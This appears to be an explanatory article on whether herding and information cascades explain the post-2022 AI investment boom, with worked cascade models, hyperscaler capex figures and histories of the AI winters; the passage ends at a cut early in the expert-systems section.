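# Herding and information cascades as explanations of AI investment booms

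## The AI spending boom and how an information cascade works

Herding means copying others' choices when one's own information alone might have led to a different choice. It is one of several explanations for the surge of investment in artificial intelligence after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Investors may copy other people's choices because those choices carry information. Economists model this case as an information cascade, in which each new decision-maker rationally ignores their own information and follows earlier choices. Investors may also copy because being wrong along with others hurts a manager's reputation less than being wrong alone. Other explanations don't involve copying. Customers may want the product, or companies may be racing for a market that only a few can win.

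Most AI spending goes into data centres and the chips inside them, and most of the money comes from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. These five American companies run the largest data-centre networks and are known in the industry as hyperscalers. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts their combined capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets, at $155 billion for 2022, $150 billion for 2023, $226 billion for 2024 and $381 billion for 2025, with a forecast of about $755 billion for 2026. Wachter and Wachter read the rise as a sign that the companies expect a large jump in productivity.

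Their June 2026 forecast already looks a little low. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) put the October guidance from the four companies other than Oracle at $720 billion to $740 billion, compared with $690 billion in the June paper. The four had spent more than $515 billion of that by the end of September. According to The Standard's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates raising worries over growing debt*, Oracle spent $55.66 billion in fiscal 2026 and expects to spend up to $95 billion in fiscal 2027, of which customers will repay up to $25 billion. Because Oracle's financial year runs from June to May, the five-company total for 2026 is between $775 billion and $835 billion, depending on which Oracle year is included.

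| Capex, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, June forecast | 2026, latest guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | up to 95 (year to May 2027) |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | about 775–835 |

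These totals are rough. They include Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so the 2022 figure is mostly a baseline from before the boom. Microsoft's 2025 figure covers the year to June 2025 while its 2026 figure covers the calendar year, which exaggerates its latest jump. The table also leaves out smaller data-centre owners such as CoreWeave and xAI, which together added about $38 billion in 2025. These problems don't change the overall scale of the spending. Wachter and Wachter put the 2026 forecast at 2.4% of American GDP, against about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, though this compares worldwide spending with one country's output. The spending is also reducing the companies' free cash flow, the money left after capex. For the four largest, it totalled about $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier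 by Fitzgerald's count.

Venture capital has followed the same pattern. The data company Crunchbase counted $65 billion of funding for AI companies in 2023, $114 billion in 2024 and $211 billion in 2025, when AI received half of all venture funding in the world (Çelebi, 2026). The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) gives a higher share. Deals of more than $100 million made up about 73% of the OECD's AI total, so a small number of very large deals accounts for most of the money. The concentration increased in 2026. Dominguez (2026), in *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3*, reported that AI took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion in American deal value over the first nine months, while the number of deals worldwide fell by 23%.

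### The argument over a bubble

People have warned about the AI boom for most of its duration. Ma (2026) recalled in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* that pessimists raised concerns whenever the market value of the chip maker Nvidia passed another trillion-dollar mark; it reached $3 trillion in June 2024. In early 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek led people to doubt whether AI needed so much hardware. Later that year, the investor Michael Burry bet against the boom, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, conceded that a bubble existed. Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025) reported in *Dizzying deal delirium* that on a single Friday in October 2025, Altman warned that "people will overinvest and lose money", David Solomon of Goldman Sachs said he expected a lot of capital to earn no return, and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos spoke of "kind of an industrial bubble".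 Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, answered that the doubters were "thinking too small". Business leaders were split, with 60% of the chief executives polled at a Yale meeting in June 2025 saying they did not believe that AI hype had led to overinvestment.

Share prices recovered from each scare and reached new highs, but the autumn of 2026 was rougher. In September the consultancy Capital Economics put AI in "the late stages of a bubble" and guessed that it would begin to burst in 2027, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say*. In October the research firm Gartner calculated that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. By the end of that month China's technology-heavy STAR 50 index had lost about 40% from its mid-year peak, according to *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling,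 2026). *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, the company's worst trading day ever, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. It also reported that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that week that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". In November The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) carried a warning that a longer surge would probably mean a worse end.

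These people were often addressing different questions. Capital Economics used "bubble" in the economist's sense, a price above what the asset's expected future income justifies, and pointed to how fast investors expect the leading AI firms' earnings to grow. Altman, Solomon and Gartner were concerned with spending that may never pay for itself. That is closer to over-investment, which means building more capacity than is best for the industry or society as a whole, though a data centre can bankrupt its owner and still be worth having for society. Sonnenfeld and Henriques ended with Charles Mackay's 1841 remark that men "think in herds", which is a claim about motive. Hood's answer is relevant to whether Microsoft is building too much this year, but is of little use to a shareholder judging whether Microsoft's shares are overpriced.

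### Copying, overpricing and overbuilding

Herding, overpricing and waste can each occur without the other two. Suppose a dozen venture funds back a start-up only because two respected funds did so before them. If they pay a fair price and the start-up succeeds, they have herded without overpaying or wasting money.

Prices can be too high even when investors don't copy each other. If every analyst works from the same public forecast of AI revenue and the forecast is too optimistic, each will independently overvalue AI shares. Economists call this spurious herding, in which people behave alike because they face the same facts and incentives. A trader may also hold AI shares they think are overpriced, planning to sell before the price falls. Ma described much of Wall Street in roughly those terms, as people who accept that the good times will end and wonder how long to stay invested. High share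 prices also don't have to lead to overbuilding, since a shortage of electricity can hold construction down while the builders' shares keep rising.

Companies can overbuild even when their shares are accurately priced. Suppose five companies each build a data-centre network for a market with room for two. Three of the networks will be surplus, but no share is mispriced if investors value each company on a two-in-five chance of winning a place in the market.

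The capex table cannot establish herding on its own, because five companies might raise their budgets together either by copying one another or by responding separately to the same surge of orders. Establishing herding requires evidence that at least some of the companies would have chosen differently had they not seen what the others did.

### The basic cascade model

In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models in which sensible people follow one another into error without being greedy, excitable or afraid of standing out. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) sets out the simplest case, which is easy to apply to an investment decision.

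Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad. An investor gains as much from backing a good project as they lose from backing a bad one, so they should invest when the chance that it is good is above one half. Investors decide one at a time. Each has a private signal, which is imperfect evidence that nobody else has, such as a conversation with a start-up's customers or an engineer's opinion of a new chip. The signal is right 70% of the time, whether the project is good or bad. Given the project's true quality, the signals are independent of one another. Each investor sees all the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them.

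Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Under this rule, a good signal multiplies the odds of success by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a bad signal divides them by the same number. A good signal and a bad signal cancel out, so an investor only needs to know how many more good signals there are than bad ones. The chance of success is 70% with one more good signal than bad, about 84.5% (49/58) with two more, and about 92.7% with three more.

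The first investor has only their own signal and follows it, so everyone watching can work out what it was. If the first invested and the second also has a good signal, the second invests too. If the second has a bad signal, the evidence is balanced at 50%. In this version, investors follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced, so the second declines. In both cases, everyone watching can work out the second investor's signal too.

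| What the investor has seen | Chance of success with a good signal | Chance of success with a bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70%: invests | 30%: declines |
| One investment | 84.5%: invests | 50%: follows own signal, declines |
| One investment and one refusal | 70%: invests | 30%: declines |
| Two investments | 92.7%: invests | 70%: invests |

Learning stops in the bottom row. After two investments, a third investor with a bad signal has inferred two good signals and holds one bad one, a net lead of one good signal. The chance of success is still 70%, so investing is the right decision given the evidence. But the third investor would also have invested with a good signal, so the choice reveals nothing about which signal they received. The fourth investor sees three investments but can count only two of them as evidence. The hundredth sees ninety-nine and can still count only two.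 The chance of success inferred from the whole queue's choices therefore stays at 84.5%, even if every investor from the third onwards privately received a bad signal.

The herd ends up backing a bad project in about 15.5% of cases. The first two investors both receive misleading good signals with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and then everyone invests. Both receive correct bad signals with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and then everyone declines. In the remaining 42% of cases their choices differ and cancel out, and the next two investors start afresh. This repeats until a pair agrees, so the chance that the herd backs the project is 0.09/0.58. On average, about three and a half investors use their own evidence before the cascade begins, and the chance that ten investors decide without starting one is about 1.3%.

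An investor acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time. Following the herd roughly halves that risk, which is why people do it. Herding falls short only when compared with pooling everyone's information. If a hundred investors shared their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong fewer than two times in 100,000.

The order in which evidence arrives can decide whether a project gets funded. Two good signals followed by two bad ones start a rush to invest, while the same four signals in reverse order leave the project without a backer. The herd is also wrong more often when signals are weak, in 40% of cases at 55% accuracy compared with 1.2% at 90%. Guesses about AI revenue ten years out are presumably closer to 55% accurate. In this example, a good project goes unfunded exactly as often as a bad one gets funded, so a cascade by itself is no reason to expect too much investment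 rather than too little.

### What the result depends on

The cascade in this example depends heavily on some assumptions but hardly at all on others, such as how investors decide when their evidence is balanced. If they toss a coin instead of following their own signal, two investments are slightly weaker evidence of success, but a third investor with a bad signal still puts the chance of success at about 57% and invests.

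An information cascade requires investors to decide in sequence. If a hundred investors had to commit on the same morning, none could copy the others, and anyone could later tell from the tally of their choices whether investing was right. Cascades can still form when investors choose their own timing, and Bikhchandani and colleagues report that this freedom strengthens the main results.

A cascade also requires later investors to see others' actions but not the evidence behind them. A fund that never hears about its rivals' deals has nobody to imitate. If everyone published their evidence, investors would still all end up making the same choice, but it would be the right one. Public signals that everyone sees at once, such as a company's results, also move investors toward the right choice. Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a modest public signal can end one.

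Cascades in this model depend on coarse choices. People can only say yes or no, so a reluctant yes looks identical to an enthusiastic one. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with a setting in which people choose any number between 0 and 1 and lose more the further they are from the truth. Each choice then reveals exactly what the person believes, and no cascade forms. If the scale is capped at 3/4, cascades can return, because everyone confident enough picks the cap whatever their signal. Capex budgets are closer to the sliding scale than to a yes or no. When Amazon raised its 2026 plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, rivals could learn something from the size of the change. A venture fund's decision to join a funding round or stay out reveals much less. However, fine-grained choices do not always prevent cascades. Banerjee's 1992 model has a continuous range of options, but only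 the exactly correct one earns a reward, so nobody gains by adjusting a little towards their own evidence. Picking the one start-up that will dominate a market is somewhat similar.

A lasting cascade also requires that no investor have overwhelming evidence. In the example, the best available signal is right 70% of the time, and two favorable signals outweigh one unfavorable one. If some investors occasionally receive near-conclusive evidence, they will act on it instead of following the crowd, and the crowd will eventually learn the truth.

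Finally, the price has to stay fixed. The third investor in the example gets the same terms as the first, although the project now looks much more likely to succeed. Shares and stakes in start-ups usually become more expensive as others buy, and if the price rises enough to reflect the evidence from those purchases, later investors no longer have a reason to copy earlier ones.

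## Where copying is likely among venture funds, technology companies and shareholders

In the cascade model, investors keep their own gains and losses, but most people who make large AI investments are spending other people's money. Venture fund managers invest on behalf of pension schemes and universities, and chief executives invest on behalf of shareholders. Their careers depend on whether those they invest for think they are good at the job, which gives them a second reason to copy others.

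### Why a manager might prefer to fail in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may mimic one another and ignore substantial private evidence. In their model, two managers consider the same project, one after the other. Each is either able or poor, and neither they nor their employers know which. An able manager receives an informative signal, while a poor one receives noise that looks the same. In the version that Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) describe in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, two able managers always see the same signal because both have found the same real evidence, though that evidence can still mislead them. The employers later see both decisions and the project's outcome, and revise their opinion of each manager.

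Suppose half of all managers are able, and an able manager's signal is right 90% of the time, while a poor manager's is right 50% of the time. A manager of unknown ability is then right 70% of the time, as in the cascade example. The project is again equally likely to be good or bad. If both managers acted on their own signals, an employer would rate the second manager as follows.

| How the second manager did | Chance of being able, if able managers see the same signal | Chance of being able, if all signals are independent |
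|---|---|---|
| Right, like the first manager | 66% | 64% |
| Right alone | 60% | 64% |
| Wrong, like the first manager | 33% | 17% |
| Wrong alone | 7% | 17% |

If able managers all see the same signal, two managers who disagree cannot both be able. A mistake they share is easier to forgive, because both may be able and have seen the same misleading signal.

Suppose the first manager invests and the second gets a bad signal. The two signals cancel, so the project has a 50% chance of success. Declining would give the second manager a 60% or 7% rating with equal probability, an average of 33%. Investing would give 66% or 33%, an average of about 50%. The second manager therefore invests. Employers who understand this learn nothing from the choice and leave the rating at its original 50%, which is still better than 33%. Later managers face the same incentive, so a long line of them can rely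 on the first manager's signal alone.

Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required able managers' errors to be correlated. If signals are independent, the second manager can expect a rating of about 41% from either choice, and so gains nothing by copying (last column of the table).

Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment* (2000), showed that this tie is a coincidence of the starting odds. Suppose everyone begins by thinking the project 60% likely to succeed. After one investment and one bad signal, the chance is back at 60%. The second manager can expect a rating of 45% from investing and 36% from declining, even though the signals are independent. The manager looks most able by backing the likelier outcome, but this can lose the employer money. If a failure loses twice as much as a success gains, a 60% chance of success doesn't justify the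 investment, but the manager makes it anyway.

Funds that copy each other to protect their reputations, known as reputational herding, have a stronger urge to do so when their private information is related, but such herding can happen even when it isn't. The theory is therefore easier to apply to AI, where one fund may have talked to a start-up's customers while another examined its software.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also found a limit to copying: managers who know a good deal about their own ability have a reason to stand out. In the example with related signals and even odds, a manager who has private reason to believe their chance of being able is above two in three can gain by contradicting the first manager. Some weaker managers will then contradict the first one too, to look able, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call "antiherding".

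### Venture funds

A start-up usually raises money in a series of rounds. In each round, a lead investor negotiates the price, and other funds choose whether to join at that price. This closely resembles the basic cascade model, because the funds make yes-or-no decisions in sequence, they can see who is leading but not everything the lead has learned, and the price stays fixed until the round closes. The price normally changes before the next round, so a fund has less reason to copy the backers of an earlier round.

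Funds are more tempted to copy each other when they have to decide quickly. If a popular round is filling up within days, a fund has little time to interview customers or test the product, so its private signal is less accurate. A lead investor who spent months on the company then looks much better informed. If the lead also rushed, the funds that follow it are relying on very little evidence. They also can't see most refusals, because funds seldom announce the deals they turn down. Investment by two respected funds is weaker evidence that a company is good if eighteen others declined, and a careful latecomer would allow for refusals it can't see.

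Reputation matters because venture managers often have to raise their next fund before most investments in the last one have paid out. Their backers therefore have to judge them partly by the companies they chose and the prices that later investors paid. A manager who missed a company that every rival invested in has to explain why. But venture funds make most of their profit from a few big successes, and investing early buys a larger stake for less money. Managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model get no such extra reward for being right alone. That reward is largest in a start-up's first funding rounds, so copying to protect a reputation seems more likely in later rounds.

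Much of the AI money goes into large, late-stage funding rounds. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* reported that OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier in 2026, equal to almost a quarter of the $515.8 billion that Dominguez counted in American venture deals over the first nine months of the year. With so much money in a few companies, investors could lose a lot by copying one another into a single bad investment.

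Concentrated investment is weak evidence of copying, because funds that separately read the same revenue figures would also choose the same few companies. A company raising billions has customers and sales to inspect, so its investors depend less on one another's choices than the backers of a new start-up do. Deal totals also omit the order in which funds committed and what each believed before it knew who was leading the round, which are the facts most needed to identify copying.

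### Technology companies and the fear of building too little

The hyperscalers can follow one another's spending closely. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, finance chief Ruth Porat reported capital expenditure of $13 billion for the quarter and told analysts to expect roughly $12 billion or more in each of the year's remaining quarters. Rivals could hear this as soon as shareholders did. Since budgets vary in size, a simple cascade is less likely than among venture funds.

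On the same call, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked whether the industry might be overbuilt by the following year. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He argued that any surplus equipment would last a long time and that Alphabet could use it across its other products.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made a similar argument in September 2025, when he told a podcast that an AI bubble was "quite possible", as Molla reported in *Zuckerberg*. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". Meta had recently committed to spending at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, a figure that also covers hiring and other business costs.

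In a post on 6 November 2025 (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025), OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that the risk of too little computing power was "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much", as quoted by PC Gamer. He said shortages were already forcing OpenAI and its competitors to restrict products and delay new features, according to Malay Mail (2025).

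Taken at face value, these are views about payoffs. A company should build if the chance of high demand times the cost of building too little exceeds the chance of low demand times the cost of building too much. If building too little would cost four times as much, the company should build whenever it sees more than a 20% chance of high demand. In the cascade example, a company with a bad signal still puts that chance at 30%. All five hyperscalers would therefore build regardless of their private signals, without needing to look at one another. An outside observer would find this hard to distinguish from herding.

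The statements can't rule out copying either. An executive who was following rivals would be unlikely to tell shareholders, and all three men had large budgets to defend. How much a company loses by building too little may also depend on how much its rivals build, in which case companies would respond to each other because they compete.

Budgets can also move together because companies respond to the same public information. In Alphabet's *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) reported that cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year, which he attributed to strong demand for AI. Amazon and Microsoft could reasonably raise their own forecasts in response, regardless of how much Alphabet planned to spend.

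The stock market may also influence how much technology companies invest. Brandenburger and Polak, in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors*, showed that managers who care about the current share price may make the choice shareholders favour, even when their own information is better. This can happen even when many well-informed companies face the same decision. Several technology companies could therefore expand at the same time to please shareholders, without copying one another. The same pressure would hold spending down if shareholders turned against it.

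### Shareholders and moving prices

Among shareholders, each purchase can raise the price for the next buyer. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and that traders again have private signals that are right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50. The first purchase reveals a good signal and lifts the price to 70, and the second lifts it to 84.5. A third trader with a bad signal values the share at 70, so they would buy at a fixed price of 50 but sell at 84.5. With a good signal, they would value it at 92.7 and buy. Each trade therefore still reveals the trader's signal, and no cascade starts.

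Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, showed that price changes prevent herding when traders have private information only about how an event affects a share's value. Herding can occur if traders are also unsure whether any event has happened.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) give an example in which informed traders know that something has happened to change a share's value, but the dealer who sets the price sees only a 15% chance that it has. The dealer assumes that most purchases are random, so two of them raise the price only from 50 to about 58. An informed trader treats the same purchases as much stronger evidence that the share is worth more. Even with a bad signal, that trader now values the share at about 69 and buys.

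Avery and Zemsky found that this kind of herding need not distort prices, because trades made during it move prices less. Bubbles become possible when people are also unsure how well informed other traders are. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe poorly informed investors who believe that most others are well informed, and so follow people who know no more than they do. This seems plausible for AI shares, since few people can know how many of Nvidia's buyers have studied future demand for chips and how many are following other buyers. Avery and Zemsky suspected that options and other derivatives would reduce the problem, because their prices carry additional information, such as how uncertain traders are.

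Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that investors see one another's trades in a single company soon enough to copy them, and expect more herding into whole industries. Not all investors can join in, because each buyer needs a seller. Professional fund managers have another reason to copy one another if their pay depends on keeping up with a benchmark such as a share index. When AI companies make up much of the index, a manager who doubts the boom risks lower pay by holding less of them than the index does.

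Hansen and Lee tested the theory by giving language models an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run in 2009 with 32 finance professionals in London. The professionals worked in groups of eight and, before learning which of two signals they would receive, said whether they would buy, sell or do nothing in each case. A computer then picked one person in the group to trade and adjusted the price. The researchers could therefore see directly whether a person's private signal would have changed their decision.

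The professionals followed their signals, buying on a good one and selling on a bad one, in 46% to 51% of decisions. In around 20% they were in a cascade, meaning that they would have made the same choice after either signal. Hansen and Lee's four models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, followed their signals in 61% to 97% of decisions and were in cascades in no more than 9%.

The 20% figure overstates herding, because people in a cascade can also trade against the crowd. When the price fully reflected earlier trades and theory predicted no cascades, the professionals' share was higher, at more than 28%. Most of those who traded in these cascades went against the trend, for instance by selling after a run of purchases. This supports Avery and Zemsky's claim that price movements discourage people from following a crowd, although the professionals used their own signals far less than the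 theory predicts.

The language models had the opposite weakness and never followed earlier traders when the dealer was slow to adjust the price, although following was the more profitable choice in over a third of those decisions. After Hansen and Lee told them when following would pay, they followed in 47% of decisions, although it would have paid in 82%. These results don't bear on reputational herding, because the professionals earned money from their own trades and had no employer to impress. The professionals also knew exactly how accurate their signals were, unlike anyone forecasting AI revenue.

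### Apple and Meta

If executives copy each other to protect their careers, hired managers should follow the crowd more closely than founders who can't be fired. Apple and Meta don't fit this prediction well, because Apple has a hired chief executive and has spent much less on AI than Meta, whose founder controls most of the shareholder votes.

Apple has a hired chief executive and has stayed out of the spending race. Its capex was $12.72 billion in fiscal 2025, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's AI spending trails far behind other megacaps* (2025), less than a fifth of Meta's that year. In November 2026 Sina's *AI资本开支狂潮下的"异类* (2026) reported that Apple's capex had barely changed since early 2023 and was below 5% of sales. Apple's free cash flow reached $136.1 billion in fiscal 2026, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026).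 That is more than twice the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta over roughly the same twelve months.

Apple's business may explain why it didn't match its rivals' spending on data centres better than its managers' confidence does. Apple mainly sells devices and doesn't rent out computing power on a large scale, so spare data centres would be worth less to it than to Amazon or Microsoft. Ottaviani and Sørensen's result suggests another possibility, that Apple's managers trusted their own judgment enough not to copy others. But because the theory allows for both copying and dissent, it can't explain Apple's choice without separate evidence of how confident its managers were.

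Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes through a special class of shares, so other shareholders can't remove him. In July 2025 he announced in a post that Meta would invest "hundreds of billions of dollars" in computing power. Reece (2025) quotes the post and remarks that Zuckerberg could move so fast because he was in sole charge. Meta's planned capex for 2026 is about five times what it spent in 2023. Fear of the job market can't explain that increase. Zuckerberg may have read his rivals' budgets as evidence of demand, which would be informational herding. He may also care about Meta's share price, as in Brandenburger and Polak's model, or believe what he told the podcast.

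The theory fits Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft better, since their chief executives are hired and have all spent heavily. Concern for reputation could have influenced those three executives, but the boom clearly doesn't depend on it.

### Telling copying from a common response

Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that it may be impossible in practice to separate deliberate copying from spurious herding, in which investors make similar decisions because they have similar information. Most of the studies they reviewed measured whether investors' decisions clustered, and some then tried to subtract the effect of public news. Capex totals have the same weakness, because companies can increase spending at the same time without copying one another.

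The timing of decisions would help show whether companies are copying one another. The hyperscalers report their results within days of one another, so a company that raises its budget in the same week as a rival had probably decided before hearing the rival's figure. Copying should appear in the next budget revision. Researchers would need to know when each board approved its plan as well as when the plan became public.

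Internal forecasts could show whether a company changed its budget because it learned from its rivals or because its managers wanted to protect their reputations. A company that learns from its rivals' plans should raise its forecast of demand, even if its own orders haven't changed. In reputational herding, managers approve spending that their own updated forecast doesn't justify. Investors who copy to gain information will also do so when nobody is watching, when those protecting a reputation have no reason to copy.

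Copying would be easiest to detect after a rival's announcement that contains no news about demand. Porat warned on the 2024 call that the timing of payments can make Alphabet's reported capex jump from one quarter to the next. If competitors raised their budgets after such a jump, they would be reacting to the number itself. Their response to a genuine expansion by Alphabet is harder to interpret, because they might match it to avoid losing customers. The equivalent test for venture funds would compare a fund's written assessments of a start-up before and after the fund learned who was leading the round.

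None of these studies has applied such tests to the AI boom. Hansen and Lee's participants traded an invented asset, and Bikhchandani and Sharma's survey was published more than twenty years before ChatGPT was released. The records that could establish whether investors and companies copied one another are mostly board papers and investment memos, which companies and funds rarely publish.

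## How herds break, and what the AI winters show

How a boom responds to bad news offers some evidence of whether investors copied one another. If many investors have each checked a project for themselves, one disappointing report shouldn't change many minds. An information cascade should break much more easily, because most investors in it have added no evidence of their own.

### Why a little bad news can stop a cascade

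In the basic example, a hundred investors may have joined, but their choices reveal only two good signals, which put the chance of success at 84.5%. Suppose an official test of the product then goes badly and everyone sees the result. Such tests are right 70% of the time, like the investors' private signals, so the result cancels one of the two good signals and the chance of success falls to 70%. The next investor invests if their private signal is good. If it is bad, the evidence is balanced and they decline. Investors are now using their own evidence again, and the same would happen if a thousand had already joined.

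The herd still goes back to investing 79% of the time. Given what everyone now knows, the next investor has a 58% chance of receiving a good signal, which restarts the cascade at once. Otherwise, the odds that the project is good return to even, and a new cascade can form in either direction. The herd abandons a bad project in about 59% of cases but a good one in less than 5%. The public signal would have to be right more than about 93% of the time to make everyone decline immediately, whatever their private evidence.

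Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast the fragility of cascades with pressure to conform, which tends to keep behaviour stable. Managers who copy others to protect their reputations might therefore stay in a boom after news that would have ended a cascade.

### A boom that collapses by itself

A cascade in the basic example lasts until outside news interrupts it. *Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models a boom that can collapse without any such news. Investors choose between an old technology with a known return and a new one that may turn out better or worse. Each period, they all decide at the same time and see roughly how many others adopted the new technology. This is closer to the hyperscalers' position than a model in which investors decide one after another, because hyperscalers see one another's total spending every quarter.

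Each investor starts with a private signal, but the signals share some of the same errors, because people read the same news and see the same product tests. A poor technology can therefore look good to almost everyone at first. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel call this a false positive. It produces a boom and bust under three conditions:

- The false positive must look much like a good technology.
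- Investors must initially think it less likely than a good technology.
- Public evidence about the technology's true quality must be weak.

The table starts with the probabilities Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel used for the 1990s internet boom. The later columns show a simplified calculation of how an observer with no private signal would revise them.

| Possibility | At the start | After surprisingly high investment | After investment falls short of the highest hopes |
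|---|---|---|---|
| Good technology | 20% | 57% | 47% |
| Poor technology that looks good | 15% | 43% | 53% |
| Poor technology that looks poor | 65% | 0% | 0% |

High early investment rules out the last possibility and shifts most of its probability to the good technology. Investors become more optimistic, more of them invest, and the added investment seems to confirm their optimism. But if the technology were good, even more people would have received encouraging signals, and investment would be higher than it is. The last column assumes that this shortfall is one and a half times as likely with a false positive as with a good technology. Given the model's returns, and ignoring changes in equipment prices, investing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 47%. The most pessimistic investors drop out first. Their departure gives the others more information about the private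 signals, and investment collapses.

If the early signals are encouraging enough, nearly everyone invests, and investors can then learn little from total investment. This prolongs the boom, although a few people with very bad signals still stay out and the truth eventually emerges. In Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's model, the boom never starts if investors can't learn from one another's choices.

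Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel fitted their model to the American economy between late 1995 and early 2001. In the simulation, output falls about 2% from peak to trough, compared with about 3% in the data. The timing fits less well, because simulated investors abandon the new technology after about five quarters, while the real boom and bust took 22. The researchers had no data for setting the starting probability of a false positive, and they chose 15%. Their finding that a boom and bust would follow 15% of new technologies, which they consider encouraging for theories of herding, just restates that assumption.

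Public evidence about AI may be too strong for a herd to last. Cloud companies publish their revenue every quarter, so investors would soon find out if AI sales were disappointing. Those reports are less useful for judging whether a data centre will pay for itself over ten years.

### The Lighthill report

Histories of AI usually describe two "winters", from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000, when funding and interest fell sharply. They often attribute the first partly to a report by the British mathematician James Lighthill. According to John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Brian Flowers, the head of the Science Research Council, requested the report to help the council decide which AI research to support. The council was the main funder of science in British universities. Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics with no background in AI, set out in the report, *Artificial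 Intelligence*, to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading and discussion.

Lighthill submitted the survey in 1972. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he saw real gains in factory automation and in the use of computers to study psychology and the nervous system, but was much more dismissive of research into AI for its own sake. One of his main objections was that methods that worked on small problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities grew too fast. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion possible ten-step plans.

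The council published the survey in 1973 in the *Lighthill Report*, with comments by four other researchers. One of them, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, argued that AI's main value was in explaining human thought, and proposed calling that work "cognitive science". McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, replied that Lighthill had left out the field's central task, studying problem-solving in general, whether or not it had a practical use or resembled the brain. He added that AI researchers had always known about the explosion of possibilities.

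British support for AI shrank after the report, and substantial research continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. The US defence research agency, DARPA, also made cuts. In 1974 it ended a grant of about $3 million a year for speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University.

The British cuts don't fit the cascade model well. One council provided most of the money, so there was no long series of funders watching one another. The council could also read Lighthill's reasons and the replies to them, whereas investors in a cascade see only what others chose. DARPA might have copied the British decision, but it also had its own reasons to cut funding. In 1969, Congress had restricted defence money to research with a military purpose, and the speech project had disappointed the agency.

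The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given Lighthill a steer before he wrote his apparently independent report. He also traced Lighthill's criticisms to a career-long belief that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. The steer affects the report's value as evidence. If the council's doubts were 70% likely to be right, and Lighthill reached the same view independently with equal accuracy, their shared view would be about 84.5% likely to be right. If he only repeated the council's doubts, the figure would still be 70%. In that case, counting the two opinions separately would be the same mistake an investor makes by treating each member of a cascade as independent evidence.

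Another historian, Thomas Haigh, disputes that there was a general collapse. In his Communications of the ACM column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, he argued that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, an American computing society's special interest group for AI, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to Haigh's lecture slides. In an interview summarised by the podcast network TWiT, he described a funding "frost" at elite laboratories such as MIT and Stanford while most of the field carried on. Joining a society costs much less than funding a laboratory, so membership could have grown while research money fell. Even so, membership nearly tripled in five years, which is hard to reconcile with a herd of researchers leaving the field.

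### Expert systems

The second winter followed a much larger commercial boom in expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules, usually taken from interviews with specialists. The best-known early success was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. From 1980 Digital used it to check that each customer's order included the right parts. By 1986 XCON had processed about 80,000 orders, and estimates of its savings ranged from $25 million to $40 million a year.

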